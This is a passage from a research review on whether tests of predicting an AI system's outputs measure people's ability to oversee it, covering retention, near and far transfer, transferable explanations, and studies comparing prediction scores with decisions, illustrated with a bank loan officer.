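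There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected the reasons people gave. People who had seen wrong explanations got lower grades for their descriptions of the styles than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = .046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The differences from the other two groups were not significant. The participants were also learning about architecture, and Baer and colleagues note that such studies measure how well people do the task, not how well they understand the AI.

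### Studies that last more than one session

Very few studies follow people beyond a single session. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, writes that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions, so nobody can tell whether the effects last. The exceptions he discusses include experiments on trust in repeated legal decisions, a field study of trust among logistics professionals, and a study of whether chess players improve with AI feedback. As he describes them, none tested whether people got better at predicting the AI.

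*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) included a delayed prediction test. Participants watched simulated robots move around a grid, then predicted the robots' routes in new layouts. During training, one group only predicted routes, a second also explained their reasoning, and a third corrected wrong routes and explained the errors. Of the 39 people who took the first test, 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for another.

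The groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the group that only made predictions got slightly worse. Narayan suggests that explaining helps people retain what they have learned, but the differences were far from significant (p = .590 for the number of correct routes). Five of the 13 people who only explained their reasoning did not return. If those five would have forgotten more than the others, the group's measured retention is too high.

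In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people played a game with an AI teammate over four sessions. Team scores rose an average of 11.2 points per session with spoken explanations, 8.0 with written ones and 4.6 with none. The researchers think explanations helped people adapt faster, but spoken explanations gave no advantage in final performance. If the groups finished with equal scores, the group with spoken explanations must have started about 20 points behind the group with none. Perhaps the explanations distracted people at first, before they caught up. Game scores also don't show whether people could predict what the teammate would do.

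Two longer or more realistic projects measured people's own skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) discusses a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy without AI fell over four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the AI, harder questions or declining effort could have caused the drop. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports two field experiments in which novices diagnosed lung cancer. Some participants had AI help during a training workshop, the later cases, both or neither. Others had help for 15 cases and then did 15 without it. Researchers could use the same arrangement to study explanations of a loan system, with participants predicting the system's decisions instead of making diagnoses.

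### What to test in a second session

Researchers can use a second session to distinguish volunteers' knowledge of an AI from their familiarity with a test. Suppose volunteers learn about one loan system and practice predicting whether it will approve each applicant. A week later, researchers randomly assign them to one of four tests. Half are tested on the same system and half on another bank's system with different rules. Within each half, some take the same kind of test as before and others take a new kind, such as choosing which of two applicants the system would reject. All four tests use new applications.

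| | Same format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| **Same AI** | **.80:** everything the volunteers retained, including knowledge they can use only in this format | **.66:** knowledge of the system that they can use in another way |
| **New AI** | **.62:** familiarity with the format | **.56:** general effort and skill at such tests |

When the question format is new, volunteers score .10 higher on the AI they studied than on the other one, which is the best evidence that they know something about that AI. When the AI is new, they score .06 higher with the familiar format. If the two benefits added up, volunteers with the familiar AI and the familiar format would score .72. They score .80, so another .08 comes from knowledge that helps only when they answer questions about the familiar AI in the familiar format.

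Researchers should swap the roles of the two systems and the two formats for half the volunteers. Otherwise, scores might differ only because the new system is harder to predict. They should also give the tests to people who did not attend the first session, because learning about the old system can worsen predictions about the new one. For example, a volunteer who applies the gap rule to a bank that has no such rule will do worse than a newcomer. If newcomers averaged .60 with the new format, the .10 difference would combine a .06 gain on the old system with a .04 loss on the new one. Earlier learning can also help with a new AI, as it did in *Transferable XAI* (2026) for people who received explanations designed for that purpose.

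### Choosing the delay

The delay before the second session should match how long the overseer's job requires them to remember what they learned. An officer who sees an applicant with a long employment gap about once a month has to remember the rule for a month. The delay could also change which explanation looks best. Suppose volunteers who studied bar charts average .80 on an immediate test and .62 a month later, while those who studied similar applications average .74 and .70. The bank would choose bar charts based on the first test but similar applications based on the second.

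Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, so a test after one day is also practice for a test after one month. Researchers who want to compare several delays should assign different people to each. They should also report how many people did not return and whether those people scored lower in the first session.

Retention scores also depend on what researchers ask people to recall. In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), participants said aloud which features they remembered as relevant to an AI's decision, then indicated whether each one raised or lowered the estimated risk. An officer who remembers that the bar chart included employment gaps, but not whether they raised or lowered the risk, would do well on the first task and badly on the second.

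### Carryover between explanations

Having each person try several explanations saves money, but what people learn from one affects how they do with the next. A volunteer who discovers the gap rule from similar applications can't forget it before he sees the bar charts. Bo and colleagues gave each participant in their main experiment only one version because people tended to keep the understanding of the AI they had formed from the first.

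Varying the order doesn't fully solve this problem. If people learn the gap rule from similar applications but not from bar charts, those who see the applications first will do well with both, while those who see the charts first will do well only with the applications. Averaged over both orders, the charts will look better than they are. Researchers can avoid this by giving each person only one type of explanation, or by using a different AI system with each type.

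Even then, familiarity with the test can carry over. The ten students who took Hase and Bansal's test twice may have had an advantage the second time, and their second tests made up about a quarter of the results.

### Comparing a person's two scores

Test–retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It measures whether people stay in the same order, not whether their scores stay the same, so it would be 1 if every volunteer improved by exactly 10 points. A low correlation could mean that the test is unreliable or that some people learned more than others between sessions. Researchers can tell these apart by retesting a group soon after the first test, before anyone has had time to learn or forget much.

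A bank might also want to promote the officers who improved most. Differences between two scores are usually less reliable than the scores themselves, because both contain error. If both tests have the same reliability *ρ* and the same spread of scores, and they correlate at *r*, the reliability of the difference is:

*ρ*(difference) = (*ρ* − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

Two 20-item tests, each with a reliability of .50, might correlate at .40. The reliability of the improvement would then be .10/.60, or about .17, which is far too low for choosing among officers. If the tests had 80 items each, reliabilities of .80 and a correlation of .64, the reliability of the improvement would still be only .44.

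### When the AI changes between sessions

If the AI is updated between sessions, volunteers who remember the old system well can appear to have forgotten it. Suppose the bank removes the gap rule between the two sessions, which changes the correct prediction for five of the 20 test applications. A volunteer who perfectly remembers the old system will score .75. Researchers should keep a copy of the original system, or at least record its outputs for the second test in advance. They can then score each answer against both versions, and this volunteer would get 1.00 against the old one. This is especially important with language models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company may change them during a study.

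People who oversee AI systems in practice also have to cope with updates. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of understanding how an update has changed a system. To measure how well people adapt, researchers could update the system for a random half of the participants and tell only some of that half. An officer who knows about the update can look for new patterns, while one who doesn't may keep predicting rejections for people with employment gaps until she notices that the system now approves them.

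## Near and far transfer

Psychologists call the effect of earlier learning on a new task transfer. Near transfer happens between similar tasks, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of a familiar engine. Far transfer happens between tasks that differ substantially in content, setting, time or form, as when someone uses ideas from chess to plan a business. A loan officer relies on transfer when her bank updates its loan system or moves her to a different one. Simulation tests mostly measure near transfer, so their value to a bank depends partly on how much its officers' new tasks differ from the ones they learned on.

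### Identical elements

In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged the belief that demanding subjects such as Latin strengthen the mind in general. As Bransford and Schwartz (1999) recount in *Rethinking Transfer*, people in one experiment practiced judging the areas of rectangles with feedback. The practice did little to improve their judgments of circles and triangles. Thorndike and Woodworth described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". Thorndike theorized that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements.

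If he was right, a volunteer who learns that the bank's system rejects people with long employment gaps can use that fact on any system with the same rule, but has not acquired a general skill of understanding AI.

Shared elements can also hurt performance. The National Academies' *How People Learn* describes negative transfer, in which experience with one set of events makes people worse at related tasks. It also criticizes the theory of identical elements for ignoring the learner, including whether she has worked out a principle that covers both tasks. A 1908 experiment by Charles Judd supports this criticism. People threw darts at underwater targets, and those who learned why the targets appeared to be in the wrong place adapted better than those who had only practiced throwing.

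For the loan system, the equivalent of Judd's principle is the origin of the gap rule. An officer who knows only that the system rejects people with gaps can't apply that knowledge to a system without the rule. If she also knows that the system learned the rule from old staff decisions, she has reason to suspect that any system trained on such decisions has copied the staff's habits.

### Nine dimensions of distance

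A century after Thorndike, researchers still disagreed about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci attributed the disagreement to studies that used the same terms for different things. They listed nine dimensions on which two situations can differ, three about the content that people transfer and six about the context. The table shows these dimensions for the loan example.

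| Dimension | A typical simulation test | The officer's work |
|---|---|---|
| **Content:** learned skill | Knowing which applications the system rejects | Knowing how to tell whether a rejection is sound |
| **Content:** performance change | More correct predictions | A different way of checking files |
| **Content:** memory demands | The instructions tell people to use what they learned | She has to realize that what she knows is relevant |
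| **Context:** knowledge domain | Loans, or sometimes abstract shapes | Loans |
| **Context:** physical | A laptop at home | A bank |
| **Context:** temporal | Minutes after learning | Weeks or months after learning |
| **Context:** functional | A paid study | A job in which mistakes harm applicants |
| **Context:** social | Alone | Among colleagues, managers and applicants |
| **Context:** modality | Choosing between two answers | Reading files, writing reports and talking to people |

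The distance from the practice cases to the test cases is short in most studies of AI explanations. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants went from 20 curves to 20 more of the same kind in one session. The distance from the test to the job is much longer. The test and the job may share a knowledge domain, such as loans, which is the similarity people notice first, but they still differ in purpose, delay and memory demands.

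Researchers can easily shorten the second distance in some ways, for instance by testing people a month later or having them write a report. Removing the instruction to predict is harder, because without it the task is no longer a simulation test.

### How often far transfer happens

Most large reviews of far transfer cover cognitive training, which *Cognitive Training* defines as practice on demanding mental tasks to improve general cognitive ability. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses in *Near and far transfer in cognitive training* and found that the benefits hardly extended beyond the trained task and similar tasks. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a similar conclusion about athletes who do general perceptual or mental exercises to improve at their sport.

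*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a review of training for older people with mild cognitive impairment, shows how uncertain estimates of transfer can be. It pooled eight trials with 586 participants and found an average far-transfer gain of 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.35 to 0.81). One trial reported a gain of 1.97, while most of the others found effects that were close to zero or differed in sign. Even near transfer did not clearly last. In four trials that tested people at least 12 weeks after training ended, the average effect was −0.07 (interval −0.31 to 0.18).

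Some researchers disagree with the pessimistic reading. *Near and far transfer* reanalyzed the data behind a claim that music lessons have no effect on cognition, and found a significant effect. One criticism in the reanalysis is that the earlier work failed to separate near from far transfer. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some researchers think transfer is rare, others find it everywhere, and others doubt that the concept is workable. Barnett and Ceci thought that a single figure for far transfer makes no sense. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no tests under other important conditions.

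These reviews are only an analogy for AI oversight. A loan officer who reads bar charts about an AI system learns facts about that system and perhaps some principles about how such systems fail. This is closer to learning physics than to brain training, which aims to improve memory or intelligence. The reviews still justify putting the burden of proof on anyone who claims that skill at predicting an AI will transfer to a task that looks quite different.

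### A ladder of tasks for the loan system

The six tasks below are ordered from most to least similar to the practice cases. In each, an officer has studied the loan system's past decisions along with explanations.

| Rung | What the officer has to do | What is new | Does forward simulation reach it? | Does counterfactual simulation reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New applicant | Predict the decision on an unfamiliar application | The case | Yes | Not directly |
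| 2. Changed field | Predict the decision on Ana if her gap had been four months instead of eight | One value in a known case | Only if two test items differ in that value alone | Yes |
| 3. Unusual group | Predict decisions on applicants from abroad, who hardly appear in the training records | The kind of case | Only if the test includes them | Only if the test includes them |
| 4. Updated model | Predict decisions after the bank has retrained the system | Some of the rules | Only with a second test on the new version | Only with a second test on the new version |
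| 5. Another lender's AI | Predict decisions by a system she has never studied | Most of the rules | Only with a test on that system | Only with a test on that system |
| 6. Unannounced fault | Notice, while processing files, that the system wrongly rejects people with gaps | The task itself | No | No |

Ordinary simulation studies cover only the first two rungs. Researchers could cover the next three with the same question formats and modest extra effort by changing the applicants or the system. A simulation test can't reach the sixth rung whatever the applicants or system, because participants only predict an output and don't decide whether anything is wrong with it.

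The order is only rough because the rungs differ on several of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions at once. The first five change the cases or the system, while the sixth changes the officer's task. She might spot the gap rule in the system she uses every day but predict another lender's decisions poorly. Someone else might predict both systems well and never question either.

On the third rung, the system's decisions about applicants from abroad may be erratic, so an officer's best answer may be "I can't tell, and I wouldn't rely on it". Officers get no credit for this answer on a test that requires a prediction for every item.

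On the fifth rung, familiarity with the question format could again explain a good score. To rule this out, researchers could have another group practice the same format on an unrelated AI, such as one that classifies mushrooms. The officers' scores would suggest that they had learned something about loan systems only if they were better than this group's.

For the sixth rung, researchers can adapt tasks such as finding bugs or spotting the odd one out, which Mueller and colleagues recommended alongside tasks in which people predict the AI's outputs. But an officer who knows that a batch of files contains bugs will look for them, so researchers would have to present the batch as ordinary work and explain afterward.

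If she misses the fault, a few follow-up questions could show why. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, distinguishes students who never learned an idea or have forgotten it, those who don't realize that it applies, and those who realize this but struggle to apply it. Researchers could first tell the officer that something in the batch is wrong, and later that it concerns employment gaps. If the first hint is enough, she knew about the rule but hadn't thought to use that knowledge. A reminder to look for patterns would probably have helped her more than a better explanation of the system.

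Failure on a transfer test is hard to interpret if the person never learned the original material. Bransford and Schwartz point out that many reported failures of transfer were failures of the original learning. In several of the experiments with AI explanations, participants were barely better than chance at predicting the behavior of the system they had just studied, so they had learned little that they could transfer.

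### Explanations designed to transfer

*Transferable XAI* is an attempt to help people from one system to a related one. Its explanations are linear, which means that each input has a weight and the explanation adds up the contributions:

output = average output + sum of [weight × (value − average value)]

The researchers describe the weights for the second system as a transformation of the weights for the first:

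*w*ₜ = *A* *w*ₒ + *b*

Here *w*ₒ is the list of weights for the original system, *w*ₜ is the list for the second or target system, *A* is a matrix that rescales or mixes the weights, and *b* is a list of amounts to add. Mathematicians call this an affine transformation. It covers three situations:

- **Different kinds of case.** The weights change by fixed amounts (*A* leaves them alone and *b* does the work). Incremental XAI, the method for explaining house prices, is an example.
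- **Different outcomes.** The system predicts something else from the same inputs, so each weight gets its own multiplier (*A* is diagonal and *b* is zero).
- **Different inputs.** Two systems predict the same outcome from partly different information, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other. *A* converts between them.

Suppose the bank has a second system for car loans. In the personal loan system, a score starts at 50, rises 2 points for every $1,000 of income above average, and falls 3 points for every $1,000 of debt above average and 8 points for every month of employment gap above average. The bank approves scores of 50 or more. Ana's income is $10,000 above average, her debt is $5,000 below, and her gap is six months above, so her score is 50 + 20 + 15 − 48 = 37. The car loan system differs only in counting gaps a quarter as much, so her score there is 50 +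 20 + 15 − 12 = 73. An officer who has learned the first system needs to remember only that change instead of a second set of weights.

To keep such lists of changes short, the researchers fitted both sets of weights together and penalized every difference between them. The penalty makes the explanations easier to remember but can make them less accurate.

#### The experiment with 400 people

The main experiment tested the second situation, in which the outcomes differ. Its 400 online participants worked on either health or air pollution. In the health version, an AI estimated a patient's risk of diabetes and of heart disease from the same six facts. In the pollution version, it estimated the concentrations of fine and coarse particles in the air. Participants were randomly assigned one outcome as the original and the other as the target.

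Everyone saw the weights for the original outcome. For the target outcome, one group saw no explanation, a second saw the original weights again, a third saw separate target weights, and a fourth saw the transferable explanation, which gave the original weights and the multipliers. In one health example, body mass index counted about the same for both diseases. Age counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes, and average blood sugar had a much weaker effect in the opposite direction.

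Each participant worked through 20 cases. They estimated the AI's output without an explanation, estimated it again with whatever explanation their group received, and then saw the actual answers. Afterward they recalled the weights and described how the two sets differed. The table gives the results for the target outcome.

| Measure | Ranking in the pollution version | Did the type of explanation matter in the health version? |
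|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of estimates | Transferable best, no explanation worst, the other two about equal | Not for both outcomes together, but its effect differed between the original outcome and the target |
| Closeness to the target's answer instead of the original's | Transferable best, the other three about equal | Not for both outcomes together after correction for multiple tests, but its effect differed between the original outcome and the target |
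| Recall of the target weights | No explanation worst, the other three about equal | Yes |
| Knowing how much each weight differs | Transferable best, the other three about equal | Yes |
| Knowing whether a weight changes direction | No explanation worst, the other three about equal | Yes |

The researchers conclude that transferable explanations worked best. The evidence is strongest for people's knowledge of how the two outcomes were related, which only the transferable explanation stated. It is weaker for recall of the weights, because all three explanations did about equally well in the pollution version.

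The version with the least to transfer gave the clearest ranking for estimates. Fine and coarse particles had nearly the same weights, and no multiplier in the researchers' example was larger than 1.1, so using the old weights for the new outcome would have caused only small errors. The weights for the two diseases differed much more, and the advantage there was less consistent. The longer list of changes may have been harder to use, as the researchers suspect.

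In the pollution version, people with the transferable explanation also estimated the original outcome more accurately, even though all four groups had the same explanation for it. Seeing both explanations side by side may have kept people from confusing them.

The researchers scored participants' estimates against the explanation's output rather than the AI's, which limits what the estimates can show about the AI. In the health version, the explanations accounted for only about 73 percent of the variance in the AI's outputs, so a participant could match the explanation's output perfectly and still often be wrong about the AI's. The main analysis also combined estimates made before and after the explanation appeared, so some of the advantage may come from reading the explanation on the screen.

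This experiment belongs somewhere below the fourth rung of the ladder. Both outcomes came from a single neural network, with the same inputs and the same table on the screen. Participants saw cases from both in random order within one session, which lasted a median of 71 minutes, and there was no later test. A classic transfer experiment would have taught people the first outcome and then the second, and compared them with people who had never seen the first. Here everyone studied both. The results are evidence about how to teach two related systems together, but they do not show whether people would connect the systems on their own a month later.

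A second experiment, with 222 people, tested systems with different inputs and had weaker results. In its health version, transferable explanations were no better than separate ones at helping people estimate the second system's outputs or recall its weights, although people learned more about how the inputs were related. Some students who tried the method while thinking aloud found the conversion table overwhelming.

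In these sessions, one student who had no explanation for the second system copied the first system's weights according to their position on the screen, even for inputs that the two systems didn't share.

### Beliefs that carry over too far

People can also transfer what they learn from an explanation to decisions that involve no AI. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments on this, one about lending.

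In the first study, 607 people decided whether to lend money to strangers based on ten personal traits, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone and 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Then they judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI. Half the design compared people who saw only the predictions with people who also saw LIME's bar charts. Nobody learned how their loans had turned out until the end.

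| Group | Correct decisions before | With the AI | Afterward, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made people's decisions worse, and the harm continued after the explanations were removed. The charts explaining the AI's predictions showed that competitiveness counted against a borrower, which many participants already believed, and they began to give it too much weight. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with explanations refused the loan 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for people without them. Participants were less willing to give up a belief that the charts contradicted. Most had relied heavily on agreeableness, which hardly affected the AI's predictions, and they went back to doing so once the charts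 were gone.

The second experiment tested farther transfer. Its 153 participants worked in real estate and estimated asking prices per square meter for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. Some saw an AI's predictions, and some of those also saw explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. In the explanations, a high share of Green Party voters in the district added about €652 to the price, and a low share subtracted about €613. Finally, all participants worked without help to price one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market.

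| Group | Chemnitz, few Green voters | Chemnitz, many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that the experts applied to Chemnitz what they had learned about Frankfurt and Cologne. The effect came mainly from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most, which supports this interpretation.

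The size of the effect is doubtful. Experts who had seen explanations priced the two kinds of district almost €3,000 apart, more than twice the difference that the explanations had shown for the other cities. That group had only 59 experts, and each priced a single apartment in Chemnitz, so chance could have had a large influence. The difference for districts with many Green voters was also not significant at the usual threshold. The experiment also did not show that the carryover did harm, because the groups did not differ significantly in how close their prices were to the real ones. The evidence of harm comes from the lending experiment, where people went on making the same kind of decision.

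Both experiments show a problem that a simulation test would miss. The bar charts gave information about the AI, but participants treated it as information about borrowers and apartments. Suppose a loan officer learns from such charts that employment gaps count heavily against applicants, and concludes that people with gaps are bad risks. She would get an excellent simulation score. But if she then moved to a branch where staff assess mortgages by hand, she might apply the same rule and turn away good customers there too.

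To check whether an explanation method makes people's own decisions more like the system's faulty ones, researchers could have participants decide some cases themselves before they see any explanations, and similar cases afterward for a product that has no AI. If the method does have this effect, a bank should not use it to train overseers, even if it raises simulation scores.

### Readiness to learn a new system

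Bransford and Schwartz think researchers find so little transfer partly because of how they test for it. In most experiments, people face the new problem alone, with no books, colleagues or chance to try something and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz call this "sequestered problem solving", after the practice of isolating a jury. They propose also testing people's preparation for future learning, meaning how well they can learn something new when they have such resources.

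In one of their examples, fifth graders and college students each wrote a plan to save bald eagles from extinction, and both groups' plans were very poor. The researchers then asked the students what they would want to find out to write a better plan. The children mostly asked about individual birds, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem eagles need and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. The college students' education had apparently taught them what to look into, though not how to save eagles.

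An overseer who meets a new AI system is in a similar position. She can read its documentation, submit test applications and talk to the developers. Before she does, researchers could ask her to list her questions. "Which applicants are missing from the training records?" is a better opening question than "How accurate is it?" Raters who didn't know which explanations she had studied could then score the list.

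They could also measure how quickly she learns. Suppose newcomers need to see 40 decisions by an updated loan system before they can predict 80 percent of its outputs. Officers who studied the old version with bar charts need 25, and officers who studied it with similar applications need 16. The share of learning that earlier experience saved is:

savings = (cases newcomers need − cases experienced people need)/cases newcomers need

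The saving was 15/40 (about 38 percent) with the bar charts and 24/40 (60 percent) with the similar applications. The two groups might have had identical scores on the old system. A negative result would mean knowing the old system had slowed people down.

This kind of test suits the fourth and fifth rungs of the ladder, where the officer knows that the system is new to her. It is a poor substitute for the sixth, because someone who hasn't noticed a fault has no reason to start learning about it. An overseer may also have no time to learn. If a software agent is about to delete a customer's records, the person watching has to recognize the danger from what she already knows.

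### How much transfer oversight requires

There is a good argument that most overseers need skill with only one system. A loan officer may use the same one for years. If far transfer is as rare as the reviews suggest, a bank should train her on that system and retrain her after each update, rather than waste money teaching her about AI in general. Experience with other systems could even do harm, as it did for the student who copied weights by their position on the screen. On this view, the right test uses her actual system and doesn't need to measure whether she could understand others.

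The opposing argument is that overseers matter most when something unplanned happens, and they can't practice on faults that nobody has discovered. Systems change, and unusual applicants arrive. People who oversee general-purpose AI agents may face a new kind of task every day. If their skill were limited to familiar cases, they would fail when oversight is most valuable.

Barnett and Ceci's dimensions resolve part of this disagreement. The loan officer does not need to apply her knowledge in a distant domain, so the discouraging results on brain training don't settle whether she can do her job. But she must use that knowledge months later, for a different purpose, without anyone telling her it is relevant. Even skill with one system therefore requires more than the near transfer that simulation tests measure. Someone who oversees many kinds of agent also needs skill that extends across systems.

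A bank can reduce some of the transfer distance through training. According to Bransford and Schwartz, people transfer an idea more readily after meeting it in several contexts. The bank could plant a different kind of fault in each of three batches of practice files: a wrong date, a rule copied from old staff decisions, and a group missing from the training records. To test whether officers had learned to notice faults in general or only those three kinds, it would add a fourth kind, left out of the practice files, to an ordinary week's work without telling them.

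## Whether simulation scores predict decisions made with AI

To test directly whether simulation scores are a guide to oversight, researchers can have people predict an AI system's outputs, have people make decisions with the same system, and compare the results. Few have done this. Most of the evidence comes from four studies from 2018 to 2021, and predictions and decisions clearly improved together in only one of them. Participants judged plates of food, apartment prices or cooking videos, or played a computer game. None of the studies recruited professional overseers.

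### Equal predictions, different decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments with pictures of food. A simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right on 75 percent of the plates. Participants saw example-based explanations, which showed four pictures of plates the AI treated as similar, and rule-based explanations, which listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. The AI sometimes recognized ingredients wrongly, and in one case it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

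In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers for 24 plates, half with each kind of explanation. The screen also showed the true fat content, so that the task would test knowledge of the AI rather than of nutrition. In the second experiment, 102 other people decided whether each plate reached the threshold. Eighteen worked without AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, again half of each kind.

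| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** all plates | .64 | .64 |
| **Predicting the AI:** plates with wrong explanations | .40 | .41 |
| **Deciding with the AI:** right recommendations | .78 | .81 |
| **Deciding with the AI:** wrong recommendations | .63 | .48 |
| **Trust in the AI (1 to 5):** people who predicted | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Trust in the AI (1 to 5):** people who decided | 3.44 | 3.68 |

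The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but people resisted wrong recommendations considerably more often with examples. Overall accuracy on the decisions would not have shown this difference either, because three-quarters of the recommendations were right, so the figures in the table average to about .74 with examples and .73 with rules.

Trust and preference reversed between the two tasks. Of the people who had predicted the AI's decisions, 62 percent said they would prefer the example-based version for judging food, but 63 percent of those who had actually judged food with the AI preferred the rule-based version, even though they missed more errors when using it.

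### The attention account

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because the tasks demand different amounts of attention. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can judge the food by glancing at the plate and accepting the recommendation. People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, and participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the pictures (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale).

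According to this account, people who were predicting worked through both kinds of explanation and preferred the easier one. People who were deciding often skipped the ingredient lists and relied on the AI. They may also have taken the harder explanations as a sign that the AI was more competent.

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try, from typical performance, which is what they usually do. If the attention account is right, a simulation test measures maximum performance, while a loan officer's daily work depends mostly on typical performance. She might be able to learn from a bar chart that an employment gap caused Ana's rejection, but never look at the chart.

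A third study offers some support. The researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same food decisions. Eight preferred the example-based explanations, as most people in the prediction task had, and ten found them easier to understand. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them. If so, asking officers to think aloud may change the behavior researchers want to observe. But these participants were mostly graduate students, and they seemed to accept wrong recommendations more often with examples, the opposite of what happened in the larger experiment.

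Neither online experiment measured attention directly, for instance by tracking where people looked. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, people making decisions had to know something about food, while people making predictions could read the true fat content on the screen.

That last detail weakens the prediction test itself. Anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored .75, well above the participants' average of .64. Participants did learn something from the explanations, since they scored about .40 on the AI's errors, where always giving the true answer would have scored zero. But a test on which people would do better by ignoring the explanations may be a poor way to compare them. The different kinds of explanation scored equally, and with almost 2,200 predictions for each kind, a true difference of more than about three points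 is unlikely.

The estimate of the difference in decisions is less precise. If the AI's errors came at the same points in both experiments, each of the 65 people saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

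Repetition doesn't remove the main limits of the design. No participant did both tasks, so the results can't show whether people who predicted the AI well also caught its errors (person-level validity). Two kinds of explanation also give only one comparison, which is too few to show whether prediction tests usually rank explanation methods correctly (method-level validity). In the abstract, the researchers write that prediction tasks "did not predict" the results of the decision task. In the discussion, they write only that prediction tasks may not do so, and the evidence supports this more cautious claim.

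### Better predictions, fewer corrections

A larger set of experiments had the same people predict an AI's output and then make a decision. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested 3,800 people with a model that estimated apartment prices in New York. The model was a simple formula that added up amounts for an apartment's features, including $350,000 for each bathroom. Everyone saw the same apartments and estimates. The only differences were whether the formula used two features or eight and whether participants could see it.

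The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would estimate for each of 12 new apartments, saw its estimate, and then gave their own. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which led the model to price them far too high. To do well on those, participants had to notice the odd layout and go below the model's estimate.

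| Presentation of the model | Predicting its estimates | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on the most unusual apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula shown | Best | More closely | Less |
| Eight features, formula shown | Worst | Least closely | Less |
| Two features, formula hidden | In between | More closely | More |
| Eight features, formula hidden | In between | More closely | More |

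People who saw the short formula predicted the model's output best, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw neither the formula nor a short list of features. Following them would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were. On the most unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices reduced to typical American levels, gave nearly the same results.

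Across these four presentations, prediction scores were a poor guide to who would correct the model. Seeing a formula reduced corrections both for the presentation that people predicted best and for the one they predicted worst, so the table doesn't show that people are worse at catching a model's mistakes when they predict it better.

The evidence on corrections is also limited. Despite the number of participants, it comes from only two faulty estimates, and a bank would need more cases than that to draw conclusions about its officers. The apartment with three bathrooms was invented, so it had no true price. The other unusual apartment was real. People with and without the formula departed from the model's estimate for it by similar amounts, but those with the formula estimated its price less accurately.

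Two further experiments examined why people missed the problem. In one, participants estimated all 12 prices before they knew a model existed. People who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. In the other, some participants saw a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers conclude that the extra information probably overwhelmed people and made them overlook the odd layouts.

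This complicates the attention account. In the first two experiments, participants had to predict the model's estimate for each apartment just before judging it, so they had good reason to study the formula. Studying it didn't protect them, and may have drawn their attention away from the apartment. A loan officer could make the same mistake by carefully adding up the bars on Ana's chart without ever asking whether an employment gap is a reason to refuse a loan. So making overseers pay attention to explanations won't be enough if they stop looking at the case.

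### Better decisions without better predictions

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) found an improvement in participants' decisions that did not show up in a prediction test. Participants answered 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. They could watch the videos, and most also saw answers from a working AI system, which was right on 16 of the 20. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of each video, gave a score for each action, object and location the system had detected, and listed the three most likely combinations.

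The researchers compared four groups of about 40 people. One had no AI, one saw only the AI's answers, one saw the answers with the AI's real explanations, and one saw the answers with explanations taken from other questions. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right. The three groups that had seen the AI's answers then predicted its answers to 20 new questions about new videos, without seeing explanations.

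| Group | Errors on the video questions | Predicting the AI afterward |
|---|---|---|
| AI with its real explanations | Fewest | No significant difference among the three AI groups |
| AI without explanations | In between | No significant difference among the three AI groups |
| AI with mismatched explanations | Most | No significant difference among the three AI groups |
| No AI | In between | Not tested |

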